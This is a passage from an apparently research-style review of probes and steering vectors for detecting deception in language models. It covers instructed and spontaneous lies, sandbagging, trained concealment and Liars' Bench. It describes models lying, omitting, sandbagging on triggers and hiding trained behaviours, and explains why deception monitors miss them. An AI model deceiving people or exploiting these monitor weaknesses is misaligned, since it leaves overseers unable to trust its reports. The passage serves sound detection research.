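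Probes trained on part of a test dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. If a dataset's own probe scores about 0.99, a transferred probe at 0.797 keeps roughly 61% of the above-chance performance, and one at 0.689 keeps 39%. Choosing a better prompt pair therefore closes some of the gap, but much of it remains. The near-perfect scores show that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups in each dataset, but that information may not concern deception. For instance, where honest and deceptive responses come from different prompts, a probe can separate them by recognising the prompt.

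The sandbagging result is puzzling because Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe scored above 0.96 on a sandbagging dataset, yet their version scored 0.518, which is close to guessing. They tested only one model and, after the first sweep, mostly one layer, so the generic probe's weakness could be partly due to Gemma-2-9B-IT or the details of the set-up. A stronger generic probe would leave less for type-specific probes to improve.

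### Why one score is worse than guessing

On known facts, the generic probe's AUROC of 0.374 means it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. With about 125 lies and 84 honest answers, the standard error is about 0.04, so the score is roughly three standard errors below 0.5 and unlikely to be due to chance.

One published example suggests a cause. A prompt about Boeing sets loyalty to an organisation against telling the truth, and the model tells the truth. The generic probe flags this answer as deceptive, while the overt-lie probe correctly classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may react to a failure to say what the role calls for, even when the answer is honest.

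von Klinski and colleagues describe the same confusion more generally. Developers train chat models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a dishonest answer is usually also a disobedient one, and a probe may learn to detect disobedience. They built a test in which the two come apart. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. One reply is "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and the other is "[11]", which is false but obeys it. They report that many existing probes strongly track instruction-following or some other feature that merely accompanies truth in the training data. In a scenario that demands a lie, a probe of this kind would score honest answers as the deceptive ones, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5.

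A probe can score below 0.5 even when the truth is still readable from the model's activations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the bit the model should report are always the same in ally conversations and opposite in rival conversations, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, the ally-only probe scored 0.006 as a truth detector on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing them, but the true bit was clearly still readable. Jayabahu cites the 0.374 score as a case where this matters but did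 not rerun that experiment.

Reversing the sign of the generic probe would raise its score on known facts from 0.374 to 0.626. The best type-specific probe, for pressure dishonesty, scored 0.697. More than three quarters of its 0.323 gain over the generic probe therefore comes from getting the direction right, and the rest from separating the two groups better. Reversing the generic probe would not work in practice, because its score on the convincing dataset would fall from 0.984 to 0.016.

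Faulty labels may also have played a part. MASK labels each response as honest or a lie by checking it against a single statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lied about something else in the same scenario, and that a language model reading the whole transcript frequently found lies in responses labelled honest. Random labelling errors could have lowered the 0.697, but they pull a score towards 0.5 and would only push it below that if most of the labels were wrong. For example, if 30% of the texts in each group belonged in the other, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.66. The 0.374 must therefore have a systematic cause.

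### Does matching the type help?

For each dataset, Natarajan and colleagues ran all the type-specific probes and reported the best score. Nobody could use this procedure in practice, because choosing the best probe requires already knowing which of the screened texts are deceptive. The procedure would also produce a gain even if the types were meaningless. Suppose 16 probes each have a true AUROC of 0.70 and make independent errors on a dataset of 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.037, and the highest of the 16 will on average be about 0.065 above the true value by chance.

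That happens to equal the average gain on the seven datasets where matching helped least. Luck probably explains less of that gain than this suggests, because many of the probes give similar scores and so make similar errors. Luck cannot explain a gain of 0.323. But on the smallest dataset, with 27 responses of each kind, the standard error is about twice as large, and a gain of 0.1 would be weak evidence that matching helped.

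A split-half check would address this kind of luck. The experimenter would pick the winning probe using half of a dataset and score it on the other half, so a probe that won through a few lucky rankings would lose its advantage. A gain that survived would probably be a real property of the probe on that dataset. But the check wouldn't test whether the *name* of a deception type predicts the right probe, because the choice would still rely on labelled examples from the dataset. A developer with such examples could train a probe on them directly, and probes trained this way scored at least 0.993 on nine datasets.

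The gain may also come from having a variety of probes to choose from. Among 16 different probes, one will probably suit a given dataset, whatever the prompts say. The 34 pairs that vary only the wording could be used to test this. If the best probe from those pairs did as well on each dataset as the best type-specific probe, the gain would come from the variety and not from the types.

Synthetic data allows a more direct test because experimenters know in advance which type of deception each text should show. The probe for the matching type was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, and it beat the generic probe for 12. If the probes were ranked at random, the matching probe would be in the top three for about 3 types on average, and for 8 or more only about once in 200 tries. The probes' names are therefore somewhat informative. The true odds are less extreme, because this calculation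 wrongly assumes that the 16 results are independent.

The 12 out of 16 result is harder to interpret, because if the generic probe is poor, an unmatched probe might also beat it most of the time. The proper comparison is with how often the other 15 probes beat the generic one on the same texts.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* is too optimistic in concluding from the synthetic tests that the full gain of 0.108 looks achievable when the type of deception is known in advance. That gain assumes the best probe is used every time, but the matching probe was not among the top three for half of the types, and it did no better than the generic probe for a quarter of the types. Real deception is also less likely to fit a single type than text generated to show one. A press officer who plays down a fault may be concealing, exaggerating and giving way to pressure in a single paragraph.

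### Clusters of probe scores

Natarajan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the scores of every pair of probes over all the test responses, then grouped the probes by similarity.

| Cluster | Probes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty |
| 3 | Backstab, hoax, pretense |
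| 4 | Counterfeit |
| 5 | The seven non-deceptive controls |

The six probes in the first cluster are almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. For example, the probes for white lies and fabricated evidence rank responses in nearly the same way, even though the two acts are very different. The 16 types therefore seem to reduce to a smaller number of directions in the activations, and a developer would gain little by running all six probes. The controls form their own cluster, which is some evidence that the deception probes respond to more than the presence of an unusual instruction.

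The counterfeit probe does not cluster with any other. Its dishonest prompt instructs the model to make up fake sources or evidence. The forgery prompt is almost a paraphrase, calling for fabricated details or evidence that make an answer more credible, but the forgery probe is in the first cluster. The hoax prompt also calls for fabricated details, and its probe is in the third. Similar descriptions of deception evidently do not guarantee similar probes, much as strategic omission and cherry-picked evidence produced steering vectors of quite different quality.

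Counterfeit may be isolated more because of its prompts than because it involves invented sources. Its honest prompt tells the model to cite only real sources, and its dishonest prompt is also about citation, but the training statements are short facts that cite nothing. The probe may therefore have learned a difference in how the model prepares to handle references. Testing several differently worded prompt pairs for counterfeit would show whether the isolation comes from the type of deception or from the wording of one pair.

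The correlations also have the same limitation as pooled AUROCs. They are computed across all ten datasets together, so two probes will correlate if both give high scores to one dataset and low scores to another, even if they flag different responses within each dataset as deceptive. Correlations within each dataset would be better evidence of whether one probe could replace another, though close agreement between two probes doesn't show that either is accurate.

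### One detector or many

The main evidence for matched probes is the spread in the results. The generic probe's scores range from 0.374 to 0.984, and the best prompt varies by dataset. The pressure dishonesty prompt works best on known facts, and prompts about concealment work best on sandbagging. These pairings make sense, but a plausible explanation is easy to find once the best prompt is known. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which deception it most fears, write a prompt pair for it and validate the probe on matching scenarios. Validation is essential because choosing a probe by name alone often produced a mediocre one.

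The advice is less useful to someone who does not know which type of deception to expect. Natarajan and colleagues suggest running several probes together in that case, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also favours multiple probes over a single direction. But running more probes raises more false alarms. If each of 16 probes wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag about 15% of them. Probes that tend to flag the same responses raise fewer false alarms in total, but they also add less coverage. Keeping the combined false alarm rate at 1% would require a stricter cut-off for each probe, which would let more deception through. None of the averages in the ten-dataset comparison accounts for this, because each uses one probe at a time.

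The failure of simple probes doesn't prove that a universal detector is impossible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) accepts that models may represent different forms of deception differently, but addresses this with more complex probes and more varied training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions that separate truth from falsehood across many subjects, some that work across a few, and some that work in only one. Their probes transferred well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies. Their findings suggest that general and specialised probes can both be useful, and that how much a specialised probe adds depends on the type of deception.

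### From deception types to manipulation categories

Several of the 16 types resemble manipulation categories in Eshuijs and colleagues' dataset. Under the impersonation prompt, the model must present itself as more authoritative than it is. Under the similar false-credentials instruction, it must imply expertise through specialised terminology but avoid outright claims to a qualification. Partial truth calls for sharing some of the truth and omitting important details, which is close to cherry-picked evidence and strategic omission. Counterfeit calls for invented sources or evidence, and the manufactured-consensus instruction calls for imaginary statistics about what professionals believe.

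Some of the names are misleading. For example, pressure dishonesty means lying because the truth is inconvenient, so the pressure is on the speaker rather than on the reader, as it is in artificial time pressure. Emotional manipulation has no obvious counterpart among the 16 types, so a probe library built from them might well miss it.

The counterfeit probe's isolation and the manufactured-consensus vector's last place among the nine are different kinds of result, although both involve invented evidence. The first concerns how a probe's scores correlate with those of other probes, and the second concerns whether a steered answer helped a judge. The other pairings don't support a connection either. Impersonation and partial truth fall in the same cluster, but of the vectors for their counterparts, false credentials ranked first and cherry-picked evidence ranked second to last.

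The comparison is suggestive at best, because it matches instructions by their wording and no experiment here tests the match. Running the 16 probes on the nine manipulation categories would test it. Gemma-2-9B-IT could answer the same 360 questions with and without the instructions to manipulate, and each probe would get a separate AUROC for each category. If the resemblances are real, the impersonation probe should outperform most of the other 15 on false credentials, and the counterfeit probe should do the same on manufactured consensus.

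## Fabrication, omission and lies told without instruction

The steering vectors and probes described so far came from experiments in which researchers told a model to deceive. A chatbot in ordinary use rarely receives such an instruction, but it may still mislead a user when the situation gives it a reason to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on each of these two kinds of deception and tested them on the other. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly. Probes trained on instructed deception were worse at detecting spontaneous deception, and they failed when they also had to distinguish fabrication from omission.

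### Two ways to get a deceptive answer

Luikham used one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each scenario stated a fact in the system prompt, and a user asked about it. In one instructed scenario, the model plays a fleet operator for autonomous deliveries. A delivery needed remote manual intervention, and the user asks whether the vehicle completed it autonomously. The system prompt instructs the model to answer honestly, to deceive by fabrication (producing false content) or to deceive by omission, and this instruction determines the label.

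The spontaneous scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive instead of an instruction. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a worker was injured because a guard on a press failed, and reporting this will bring heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. GPT-4.1 Mini, acting as a judge, labelled each answer as honest, fabricating or omitting. Luikham matched honest and deceptive answers within each list of scenarios, so a probe could not do well just by detecting the incentive.

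The table gives results at layer 35 of 80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive answers the probe flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
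| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Spontaneous deception is also harder to detect, which accounts for part of the gap between 0.999 and 0.918. When tested on instructed deception, the probe trained on spontaneous deception achieves nearly all of the above-chance performance of a probe trained on instructed deception. In the other direction the figure is about 87%, so the asymmetry is fairly modest.

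But the 0.918 depends on two choices that a developer would struggle to make in advance. The instructed probe did best when Luikham trained it on the last prompt token and applied it to the answer tokens, which is an odd combination. The choice of layer also mattered. In one run, the probe's balanced accuracy on spontaneous deception was 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.873 at layer 35. Probes trained and tested on instructed answers scored 1.000 at all five layers tested, so a developer could not use those scores to pick layer 35. The spontaneous probe scored at least 0.820 on instructed deception at every layer.

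### Why transfer can be uneven

Suppose one activation responds to an instruction to deceive, and another responds to a conflict between the answer and the facts the model was given. In the instructed data, both differ between honest and deceptive answers. A probe trained on this data can separate the two groups perfectly using the first activation alone, and it will rely mostly on that activation if it is the clearer signal. The spontaneous data contains no instructions to deceive, so the first activation is the same for honest and deceptive answers, and the probe has little information to tell them apart. A probe trained on spontaneous data has to use the second activation, which works in both settings.

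Luikham offers two explanations. The first is that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. The second is that it is harder for a probe to use quirks of the prompt to fit a judge's noisy verdicts than to fit labels that follow the prompt exactly.

The geometry supports a partial overlap. Luikham took the difference between the averages for deceptive and honest answers in each setting, then measured the cosine between the two resulting directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. At a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of each direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the other, so much of each direction could reflect features specific to one setting.

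*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. A detector tested on two Llama models separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies by the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by the 70-billion-parameter one. These lies misled by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented surrounding detail, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Most manipulation is closer to these subtle lies than to the deception in Luikham's scenarios, which is probably much plainer because the scenarios involve a direct question about one known fact.

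### Telling fabrication from omission

Luikham also trained probes to sort answers into three classes. The figures are the share of each class that the probe labelled correctly. Guessing at random, evenly among the classes, would label about a third of each correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
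| Spontaneous | Instructed | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

The probe in the last row scored perfectly on its own data but missed most spontaneous deception of both types. Luikham describes this as no better than chance, which is slightly too harsh, because the three figures average 0.517 and the probe almost never mislabelled an honest answer. Its cut-offs may be in the wrong place for spontaneous data, and if so, a few labelled examples could correct them. An AUROC for each type would show whether the probe still ranked deceptive answers above honest ones, but Luikham gives only accuracies here.

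The spontaneous probe detected omission less well than fabrication, scoring 0.771 against 0.925. Some of that gap may come from the labels. Luikham rated 120 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings. The judge sometimes counted an answer as omission because it left out a detail that the user didn't need. It also tended to treat the two types as mutually exclusive, so an answer that invented one fact and hid another could receive a low score for omission.

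These results don't measure transfer between fabrication and omission, because every probe in the second table saw both types in training. To measure it, an experimenter would train a probe on fabricated and honest answers, test it on omissions and honest answers, and then repeat the test with the two types swapped. Good three-way sorting doesn't show whether probes transfer either, because two types can be easy to tell apart and still share a feature that separates both from honesty.

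*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, comes a little closer, with separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector for all three types scored 0.943, but falsification made up most of the positive examples, so that score is weak evidence of how well the detector catches concealment. Even the falsification probe caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs when its cut-off was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

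### Directions that control without detecting

Luikham also used the difference-of-averages directions for steering, and the asymmetry was reversed. The judge scored answers for omission from 0 to 100. On spontaneous scenarios, subtracting the instructed direction from the activations cut the average omission score from 49.7 to 17.4, nearly as much as subtracting the spontaneous direction did (to 14.0). On instructed scenarios, subtracting the spontaneous direction cut the score from about 80 to 40.2, while subtracting the instructed direction cut it to 14.3. By the relative measure that Tan and colleagues use, the instructed direction kept about 90% of the effect when applied to the other type of scenario, and the spontaneous direction kept about 61%.

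The same hypothetical pair of activations could explain both asymmetries. A component that represents "I have been told to deceive" makes a detector unreliable when nobody has given that instruction. The component is still useful for steering, because adding or removing it works somewhat like giving or withdrawing the instruction.

The tokens that worked best for detection produced a poor steering vector. A probe on the last token of the prompt barely predicted spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604), yet the direction taken from that token produced the drop from 49.7 to 14.0. The answer's own tokens gave an AUROC of 0.981, but subtracting their omission direction at the same strength left the score at 55.2, within the range that random directions produced, and made the text less coherent. At half strength, the direction did reduce omission, to 37.4.

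This is a clear example of the gap between prediction and control, but the probes and steering vectors differed in more than token position. Luikham fitted the probes by logistic regression at layer 35 and steered with differences of averages at layers 19 to 32. The comparison therefore shows that a good detector and a good steering vector can come from different places, but not that a single fixed direction worked for one purpose and failed for the other.

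### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and co-authors released in November 2025, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. As *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets. These include the following:

- **Instructed deception.** The system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer about a simple fact.
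- **Convincing game.** The model claims a trait opposite to the one it normally ascribes to itself, such as being selfish rather than supportive.
- **Harm-pressure choice.** A user with a stated harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, and the model picks an answer other than its usual one.
- **Harm-pressure knowledge report.** The same kind of user asks only whether the model knows the answer, and the model falsely denies it.
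- **Gender secret.** Developers have trained the model to assume that the user is, say, male, and to deny knowing the user's gender.
- **Soft trigger.** Developers have trained the model to underperform on a reading test when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase.

An LLM judge and several probes were tested on the benchmark, including one probe trained on instruction pairs and one that reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The judge did best overall, but it failed to detect false denials of knowledge. The only probe that detected them was trained on the benchmark itself. "I don't know the answer to the question" is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the lie.

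Lies that a reader can't recognise from the transcript were the clearest failure, but probably not the only one. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), activation probes and classifiers based on the probabilities of follow-up answers both had near-chance accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the same data to measure transfer directly. They trained small neural-network probes on instructed deception in four models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on three other kinds of lie. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed deception and 0.67 on the other three kinds. They transferred best to the convincing game (about 0.80), in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. On harm-pressure choice, they were close to chance for two of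 the three models with data.

In all three settings, the label depends on what the model said under neutral conditions, so no single transcript contains it. Across a whole dataset, though, wording can still predict the label. For the Qwen model, 540 of the 571 lies about knowledge were plain denials, compared with 47 of the 2,000 honest responses. A rule that flags every plain denial would have an AUROC of about 0.96, well above the probe's 0.870. Goyal and colleagues therefore also scored the denials alone, where wording is of little help, and the probes got between 0.62 and 0.69. This is some evidence of a weak signal about hidden knowledge.

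For probes with full access to the activations, increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 examples of instructed deception raised the AUROC on instructed deception by about 0.05 but lowered it on the other kinds by about 0.03. We would expect this if the extra examples mostly taught the probes to recognise an instruction to lie.

Faulty labels may have made some of these results look worse. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the harm-pressure choice data for Llama-3.3-70B. It disputed the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disputed sample were mislabelled, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.66. Goyal and colleagues' probes scored 0.49 on that data, so bad labels alone are unlikely to explain such a low score.

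Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or a belief, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they held the belief. An instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these trained ones. It did little better when a model's secret about the user's gender came from a prompt rather than training. For that behaviour at least, the kind of lie itself seems hard for the probe to detect, whether it comes from training or a prompt.

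*Telling FIBS*, by contrast, reports that probes trained only on falsehoods about the context also detected falsehoods about the model itself. Their AUROC on politically motivated ones was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model, but they scored only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths. Narrow training data may therefore explain much of the poor performance on Liars' Bench.

### One honesty direction in four settings

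The most optimistic result comes from a 2026 steering experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers used 50 scenarios, each with one system prompt that called for honesty and one that called for dishonesty. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations of the model's own answers and used the regression's weights as a single honesty direction for steering. Their most effective method shifted only the tokens that the classifier labelled dishonest.

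On MASK, the share of honest responses rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. In the social deduction game *Among Us*, where impostors have to lie to win, steering the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. On AuditBench, a set of models trained to conceal a habit, an investigating agent's success rate at uncovering the habit rose from roughly 40% to about 85%. A model made broadly dishonest by training on risky financial data went from 46.2% to 79.4% on MASK.

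Steering can raise the honesty rate by making all answers more candid, even if the vector carries no information about which answers were dishonest. When the researchers added the same vector to every token, honest or not, the MASK score still reached 77.1%. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that one direction represents dishonesty in general, or that a probe along it would catch every kind.

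The selective method also steered harmless answers, because the activations of Llama's answers to ordinary requests often fell near or below the boundary. On everyday tasks, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, when equal quality would give 50%. The direction was too imprecise for everyday steering at that setting, and a detector using it with the same cut-off would have raised many false alarms.

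More than one direction can also produce honesty. Luikham's instructed and spontaneous omission directions, taken from the last token of the prompt, were almost perpendicular at layer 35, with a cosine of 0.008. Steering with either one reduced omission in both the instructed and spontaneous settings. If the directions are also nearly perpendicular at the slightly earlier layers where Luikham steered, the success of one direction is weak evidence about whether others exist. All four settings involve lying or concealing something under questioning, so they cover a narrower range than they appear to. None of them scores answers that are accurate sentence by sentence but misleading as a whole.

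### Leaving things out and making things up

Omission matters more for manipulation than its share of the training data suggests. Without steering, Luikham's model averaged 49.7 for omission in scenarios designed to tempt it to omit, but only 6.2 for fabrication in scenarios designed to tempt it to fabricate. A detector trained mostly on fabrication would target the rarer behaviour, at least in this model.

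A probe can also read a fabrication more directly than an omission. The model computes activations for each token of an invented credential, but a missing fact has no tokens, so the probe has to find a trace of it in the activations for other words. That was possible in Luikham's scenarios, where the system prompt stated the fact and the user asked about it directly. In the herbal supplement example, the seven unfavourable trials might be in the model's training data but play no part in the answer. A probe would then have much less to find, even though the reader is misled just as badly.

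A method that compares answers, such as JUSSA, may be better at detecting omission, because an honest alternative can include the facts that the original answer left out. The strategic-omission vector's good result is weak evidence for this.

Luikham's results don't include distortion, which is essentially paltering and is the type of deception closest to cherry-picked evidence. Luikham had planned to include it but had difficulty getting the model to produce it without instruction.

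## Attempts to make probes work on unseen types

A probe can use any feature that separates the two groups in its training data, even one unrelated to deception. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it works only in the training data. A shortcut can be a phrase in the prompt or a writing style, such as the disclaimers that might explain part of JUSSA's gains. Type-matched probes help only a developer who knows which type of deception to expect, so other researchers have tried to remove the shortcuts.

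Some attempts vary the training examples, and others limit which directions in the activations a probe can use. Training on varied writing styles was tested only on new styles. Limiting the directions was tested on new kinds of deception, which is harder, and in the best case it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. That result comes from one model and one training dataset.

### Lies about new topics

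A perfect transfer score can be weak evidence that a probe generalizes. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. It trained linear probes on the last token's activations, about 70% of the way through the model. The probe trained only on geography separated lies from honest answers in science and history with an AUROC of 1.000, and every other pairing of subjects gave the same score.

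But every lie followed a prompt that began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A rule that flagged any mention of a game would also have scored 1.000. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the prompt template. The experiment shows transfer across topics, which is much easier than transfer across kinds of deception.

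In a later test, Nyoma used different templates for training and testing. Probes trained on lies from the fiction game had to detect lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. In the bluffing game, the model tries to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. This is better evidence of generalization, but in both games the model is still following an instruction to state a falsehood about a simple fact.

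The lie prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match, the score of a probe moved from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The drop shows that a change unrelated to honesty can reverse a probe's ranking. It doesn't prove that the probe had relied on length, because the filler disturbed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly.

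### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is high when a text uses the language of professional authority, and the second is high when a text is likely to leave the reader with a false belief. A developer trains a probe on false credentials and then tests it on cherry-picked evidence. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | First activation | Second activation | Probe score |
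|---|---|---|---|
| Training, honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training, honest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, false credentials | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Training, false credentials | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Test, honest | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Test, honest | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Test, cherry-picked evidence | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Test, cherry-picked evidence | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The probe weights each activation by how much higher its average is in the manipulative training texts than in the honest ones. The differences are 6 for the first activation and 2 for the second, so after dividing both by 2, the score is three times the first activation plus the second. This score separates the training texts perfectly. In the cherry-picked evidence category, the manipulative text scores higher than the honest one in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

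The second activation alone would have scored 1.0 in both categories, but the probe gave it a third of the weight of the first activation, which works only for false credentials. The probe scores below 0.5 on cherry-picked evidence because the honest summaries happen to use slightly more professional language. If such language were equally common in both groups, with values of 0 and 2 in each, it would only add noise and the AUROC would be 0.75.

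Testing on new examples of false credentials would not reveal the problem. Adding the four texts on evidence to the training data would fix it, because any linear probe that separates all eight texts has to give the second activation more than twice the weight of the first. Removing the first activation from the probe's inputs would also fix it. In a real model, however, nobody knows in advance which directions behave like the first activation and which behave like the second.

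Jayabahu found a real case of this with Llama-3.1-8B in the game where the model tells the truth to allies and lies to rivals. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations, differing only in the wording of the system prompt. Both read the secret bit perfectly in new ally conversations under the first probe's system prompt. On the same rival conversations, the first probe scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. Jayabahu calls the underlying problem, in which two possible labels agree on every training example, perfect aliasing.

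### Training on varied styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tries the first solution, more varied training data, on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main training set has 1,000 factual questions. The model answers each one twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Probes on the last token of the answer scored at least 0.998 on new questions of this kind.

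The study first compares four accounts of how a model might encode deception. Deception could lie along one direction in the activations or along several. It could also form a cone, where moving along a direction would signal deception but moving the opposite way would not signal honesty. Finally, probes might be detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word, measured as entropy, rather than deception.

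The evidence against the entropy account is strong. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between probe scores and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the activations that varied with entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The study is inconclusive about the cone.

It rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction along which the activations vary most scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe using five such directions scored above 0.90. This argument is weak because the direction of greatest variation need not be the best one for detecting deception, and the full linear probe, which scored at least 0.998, is itself a single direction.

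The test for several directions is also doubtful. It measures how much the differences between honest and deceptive activations vary along their main directions, then repeats the measurement after randomly reversing some of the differences. No direction passed. But reversing a difference doesn't change its squared length along any direction, so the randomly reversed data should vary at least as much as the real data, and the test had little chance of finding anything.

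The results of transfer between datasets are much better evidence against a single direction. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model and adds two datasets, one of role-play that requires a character to deceive and one of answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
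| False answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Each probe does well on its own dataset, so the low scores on the others come from poor transfer, not from hard datasets. The probe trained on false answers ranks contradicted beliefs the wrong way round, much as the two-dimensional probe did with cherry-picked evidence. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on role-play transferred better, scoring 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two datasets.

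Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the test dataset did not help on average. Exactly how poorly the probes transferred is uncertain, because the layer analysis gives an average of 0.602 for the largest model's transferred probes, while the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418.

The fix targeted changes in style rather than these three datasets. When the experimenter asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk and heavy sarcasm, the largest model's probe fell to an average of 0.485. A new probe trained on the plain answers and four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. The same procedure gave 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

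Most of the apparent recovery in the largest model came with a change of layer rather than from training on varied styles. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and there a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles, up from 0.485. Training on varied styles added another 0.062, bringing the average to 0.983. That gain still matters, since it cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 8% to 2%. Sarcasm remained the hardest held-out style, at 0.932.

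The style-varied probe may also have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which would work in every style because the honest prompts always began with "Answer honestly" and the deceptive ones with "Deliberately give a false answer". The plain probe was already responding to the instruction even when the model answered correctly, as it did in 29% to 41% of the supposed lies. No result shows whether varied styles help with role-play or contradicted beliefs.

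Developers can also change the training data to target a known shortcut. To stop a probe from confusing truth with obedience, von Klinski and colleagues trained one on examples in which the two conflict. It scored 0.976 in a role-play condition where some earlier probes fell below chance, and at least 0.900 in both role-play conditions for all three models. This approach is less useful against shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

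### Restricting the probe to fewer directions

Yoo and Skapars (2026) try the second solution in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* ("OOD", or out of distribution, means unlike the training data). Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they train on one dataset of role-play lies and test on three other datasets. In two of these, the model plays a trader who has used inside information. In the first it has to report on the trade, and in the second it has already hidden the information and has to confirm that it used none. The third dataset tests for sandbagging.

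The method starts with the average activations of each role-play answer at layer 15. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these vary most, followed by the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Yoo and Skapars keep the first 100 of these components. They choose a subset *S* and fit a probe that can use nothing else:

*score = Σₖ wₖ(uₖ·h)*, summed over the components *k* in *S*

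Here *h* is the list of activations after rescaling, *uₖ* is the direction of component *k* and *wₖ* is its weight. The weights always come from role-play answers. Versions of the method differ only in the choice of *S*.

To find out how well any subset of components could do, they ran a greedy search. Starting with no components, it repeatedly adds the one that most improves the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset, and stops when the gain is 0.001 or less. It selected 8 to 15 components. Because the search needs those labels, a developer could not use it on an unseen type of deception.

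The practical version needs no test data. For each component, GPT-5-mini reads the eight role-play answers with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, describes the contrast, and rates from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of the 19 separates answers that deny and deflect from answers that give details.

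| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
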